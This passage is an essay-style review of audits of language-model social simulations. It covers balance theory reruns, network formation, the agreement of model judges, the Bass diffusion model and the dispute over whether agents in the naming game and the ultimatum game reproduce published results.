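Removing the hint didn't make the agents realistic. Each agent's persona included a level of education, and an agent playing someone with little schooling is unrealistic if it rejects a story because the language model knows some meteorology. The auditors report no comparison of either version with real people's reactions to the same stories. The rerun shows that the spread of belief in the original depended heavily on one sentence, but not how far the stories would spread among humans.

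### Friends, enemies and missing facts

Cisneros-Velarde tested balance theory, which the psychologist Fritz Heider set out in 1946. A group of three is balanced if everybody is friends, or if two friends share an enemy. In a later version, three mutual enemies also count as balanced. If Ana is friends with both Ben and Carla, who hate each other, the group is unbalanced, and the theory predicts that somebody's feelings will change.

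In the original prompt, an agent reads its opinion of one person, that person's opinion of a third person, and its own opinion of the third person. It must then say whether its new opinion of the first person will be negative or positive. This is close to a textbook exercise on Heider's theory, which agents often cited when explaining their answers.

The auditors reran the study on Llama 3 70B. Each of the three agents either likes or dislikes each of the other two, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible starting points, and the auditors ran each one ten times. With the original prompt, 60.7% of the groups were balanced. In the auditors' version, the agents had names and personalities, had to infer from a group conversation who liked whom, and described their opinions in their own words. A separate program scored the descriptions as positive or negative. Only 34.4% of the groups in this version were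 balanced.

The auditors conclude that language models don't seek balance on their own and only act it out when the prompt supplies the theory. But the agents also had fewer facts in the conversation. If Ana hasn't noticed that Ben and Carla hate each other, she has no reason to drop either of them, and a human in her place wouldn't either.

The auditors tried some of their changes separately. Giving agents personalities lowered the share of balanced groups by 14 points. The change meant to keep agents unaware of the theory lowered it by 26 points, as much as the whole redesign did. But that change replaced the stated relationships with a conversation, so it hid the facts about the relationships as well as the theory.

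Some agents did know that two of their friends were enemies, and they typically remarked on the problem and kept both friendships. This supports the auditors' view, although it also looks like the politeness that made Isabella accept everybody's ideas for her party. The same politeness could produce balanced groups, since a model that makes agents friendly to everyone would make all three friends, so the 34.4% figure is hard to interpret. If a balanced group requires both members of each pair to feel the same way, only 5 of the 64 possible combinations qualify, or about 8%, so even groups of redesigned agents were balanced far more often than chance would suggest.

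A fairer version would give agents the facts in a form that doesn't resemble the theory. For example, someone could mention that Ben and Carla haven't spoken since a wedding, and the researchers could check that Ana understood this before asking her about either of them.

### The pattern that survived

In the rerun of the telephone game, the auditors removed an instruction to pass messages on "as accurately as possible", and the messages lost their meaning faster. In the herd study, they replaced the prepared list of answers with a discussion, and agents gave up their own answers less often.

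The friendship network finding held up in the audit. De Marzo and colleagues had found that a few agents collected many friends while most had few, as in many real networks. But each newcomer could see how many friends everybody had, so it could easily favour popular agents. In the auditors' version, a newcomer talked with every existing member, wrote one sentence about each, and chose up to three friends from these impressions. A few agents still became very popular, and the measured shape of the network was statistically indistinguishable from the original.

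This is modest support, because the comparison was imprecise and a network of 300 agents can't show much about extreme popularity. The auditors did not use the original 2,500 agents because that would have required too many conversations. If every newcomer talks with everybody already there, even 300 agents need 44,850 conversations.

The five reruns don't show how many of the other 571 results would disappear, because the auditors chose studies that had failed on minimal control or unawareness, had released complete code, and made claims about human behaviour. None of the five simulated a town. Nobody has yet removed from Smallville whatever the six models would classify as steering and checked whether news of the party still reaches thirteen characters.

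### How reliable are the auditors' judges?

Language models judged whether a prompt steered the agents, so the auditors compared them with people on 33 simulations from 20 papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When the auditors checked how well models sorted papers, observed agreement was 97.0% and chance agreement was 67.3%, so kappa was 0.297 / 0.327 = 0.91. Kappa averaged only 0.49 for judging whether prompts were steering or neutral. If the two kinds of prompt were equally common, this would mean that model and human agreed about three times in four.

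The models also disagreed with one another. GPT-5.6 passed 28% of all simulations on minimal control, while Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73% and had the lowest kappa, 0.24. Of the eight open-ended societies, GPT-5.6 passed two and Gemini five. The auditors noticed that models tended to treat personality traits as steering, whereas the human judges considered them a necessary part of a varied population. In simulated towns, nearly everything a character does starts from a persona, so the 37.5% may be too low. The judges' disagreements also make it imprecise.

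The finding that towns lack human data is firmer because it only requires reading what each paper compared its results with. It also matches how designers have tested towns so far.

A simulation could pass all six PIMMUR tests and still depend on details that should not matter. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses such details, and Bin Tareaf cites it for the finding that the format of a persona can change outcomes by tens of percentage points.

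### An old argument about elephants

Social scientists were arguing about simulated people long before language models. In an agent-based model, many simple agents follow rules, and the researcher looks for patterns that nobody programmed directly. The classic example is Thomas Schelling's work on segregated neighbourhoods in the early 1970s. Critics objected that the rules were guesses and that a researcher with enough settings to adjust could match any data.

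In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) argue that language models may make a simulation's results even harder to check, although they seem to answer the complaint that simulated agents are too simple. Nobody can trace why a model with billions of parameters gave a particular answer, and it may answer differently next time. It may also play a stereotype of a group instead of a typical member, or invent things. After reviewing the field, they conclude that researchers often rely on whether a simulation looks right, or on outcomes only loosely connected to the mechanism they want to explain. In an earlier version, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), they wrote that many studies relied on subjective judgements of "believability" alone.

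The audit classifies checks by whether they use something outside the simulation and whether they are subjective or objective. Smallville's viewers were an outside but subjective check, while a comparison with GPS records is outside and objective. Running a town again with slightly different settings is objective but stays inside the simulation, so it can show that a result is stable but not that it is true of people.

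Adding detail also has a cost, which Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, explain with a thought experiment. They start from the Bass model, which describes how a new product spreads:

new adopters = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

F is the share of people who already have the product, p measures the influence of advertising, and q measures the influence of other people. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.15, about 1% of people adopt the product in the first year. When half of them have it, the adoption rate is (0.01 + 0.075) × 0.5, or 4.25% a year. Readers can calculate the effect of doubling advertising by changing p to 0.02.

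Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the formula with a hundred language-model agents, including Novy, who loves gadgets, and Stony, who distrusts them. Each step of the model is a year, but a conversation lasts minutes, so one chat has to stand for a year of influence. Novy and Stony will probably discuss the weather unless the prompt forbids it. If the prompt lists criteria for buying, the conversation becomes unnecessary and the agents are following rules again. Stony has to stay cautious to be in character, but he also has to change over the decades, or the product will never spread. When the simulation ends, the reason for the result is hard to find in thousands of pages of dialogue.

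Each repair makes the agents less natural, and they never become as clear as the formula. Zeng and colleagues call this an "uncanny valley" between a good model and a lifelike person. They think language-model agents suit situations where wording and meaning matter, time passes at its natural speed, characters stay much the same, and researchers aren't studying patterns across a whole society.

A sandbox town fits this description better than the imaginary product market does, because its characters live through their days at a natural pace and what they say to each other matters. But its designers usually also want to know how news, friendships or crime spread through the whole population, and the criticism applies fully to that question. The Smallville researchers could trace who had told whom about the party only because there were twenty-five characters and two days of records.

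Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that even perfect characters would not be enough, because what people do depends heavily on what they can see, what the rules allow and what they must give up to do it. The same population may behave quite differently under another voting system or another way of ranking posts. Designers often treat such things, and the order in which agents take their turns, as technical details, although they can determine the outcome. Li and Tao want them written out as part of the model so that other people can vary them.

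Smallville has such details too, including how far a character can see and how the program prompts the model to decide whether that character should start a conversation. News will probably spread faster in a town whose residents start twice as many conversations, whatever their personalities.

### Experiments the models may have read about

The most heated dispute is about whether anything in these simulations emerges. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli published a study of the naming game, which Bin Tareaf also used later. Both agents in a pair gained 100 points if they chose the same name and lost 50 if they didn't, and each agent saw only its own past rounds. The groups settled on one name without central direction.

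Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, reply that the models may be repeating what they have read. Data leakage means that a test contains something the model saw in training. Scientists have published results on games like this for decades, so an agent might recognise the situation and behave as the literature describes. Barrie and Törnberg showed a version of the prompt to fourteen models, ten times each. Most identified a coordination game and gave repeating the same choice as the best move after a match, and many predicted that the players would settle on one choice. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the program itself cuts an agent's list of names after a match, which makes further matches more likely.

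In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked several models whether they thought they were playing against one person or a whole population. The models always answered that there were two players, as the prompt describes. An agent that followed the advice for two players would stick to the first name that worked. Different pairs start with different names, so the group would then never agree, but in the experiment it did.

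They have other evidence that the agents weren't following a script. A small group that insisted on a new name could overturn the one everybody else was using. Groups running on Llama 3.1 sometimes abandoned an agreed name without that pressure. And groups favoured certain names even when their agents had shown no preference when tested alone.

This is a good answer to the idea that models reproduce a known result, but a weaker one to the broader charge, because a stubborn minority can also overturn a convention among simple rule-following programs. An agent that repeats successful names and gives up failing ones would produce much of what Flint Ashery and colleagues saw, and it could have learned this habit from the scientific literature, from ordinary text or from the prompt. They also concede that the ultimatum game may be unsalvageable. In their informal tests, most models' responses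 attributed their choices to published research.

Settling the dispute required a game whose familiar answer is wrong. Bin Tareaf built several by changing the pay-offs. In his ultimatum game, a player who refuses an offer gets 40 points instead of nothing, so refusing is better than accepting anything lower. Only one of the twelve models, the one trained to reason step by step, used 40 as its cutoff. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37. People in the ordinary game tend to refuse offers below about a third of the total, so the model seems to have used a remembered human limit instead of the one the new rules called for. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40, which doesn't look like memory or calculation.

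In human experiments, a stubborn minority overturns an established name once it makes up 21 to 25% of the group. Bin Tareaf could estimate this share for seven models, and all seven estimates fell outside the human range.

Leakage does happen, but it doesn't explain everything these models do, so a designer has to test for it case by case. The PIMMUR auditors suggest using models trained only on historical text, which can't describe experiments carried out later. That text would contain nothing about *The Sims* or Smallville, but it would also contain nothing about modern life, so the simulated town would have to be set in the past.

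### What the defenders promise

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) takes a middle position. It lists the familiar worries, including bias, too little variety in behaviour and the difficulty of checking results, but suggests that "are language models suitable for social simulation?" is not the central question.

The best-known defence is *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* by Anthis, Liu, Richardson and colleagues (2025). They define such simulations as the use of language models to produce "accurate and verifiable data" that researchers can use as if it came from human participants. Their argument is about how the method could develop. The definition is demanding, but a model that predicts survey answers can meet it because researchers can ask real people the same questions and count the matches.

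A simulated town can't meet this standard yet, but someone could start by visiting a few dozen cafés and counting how many guests come to a party the owner announces a day ahead.
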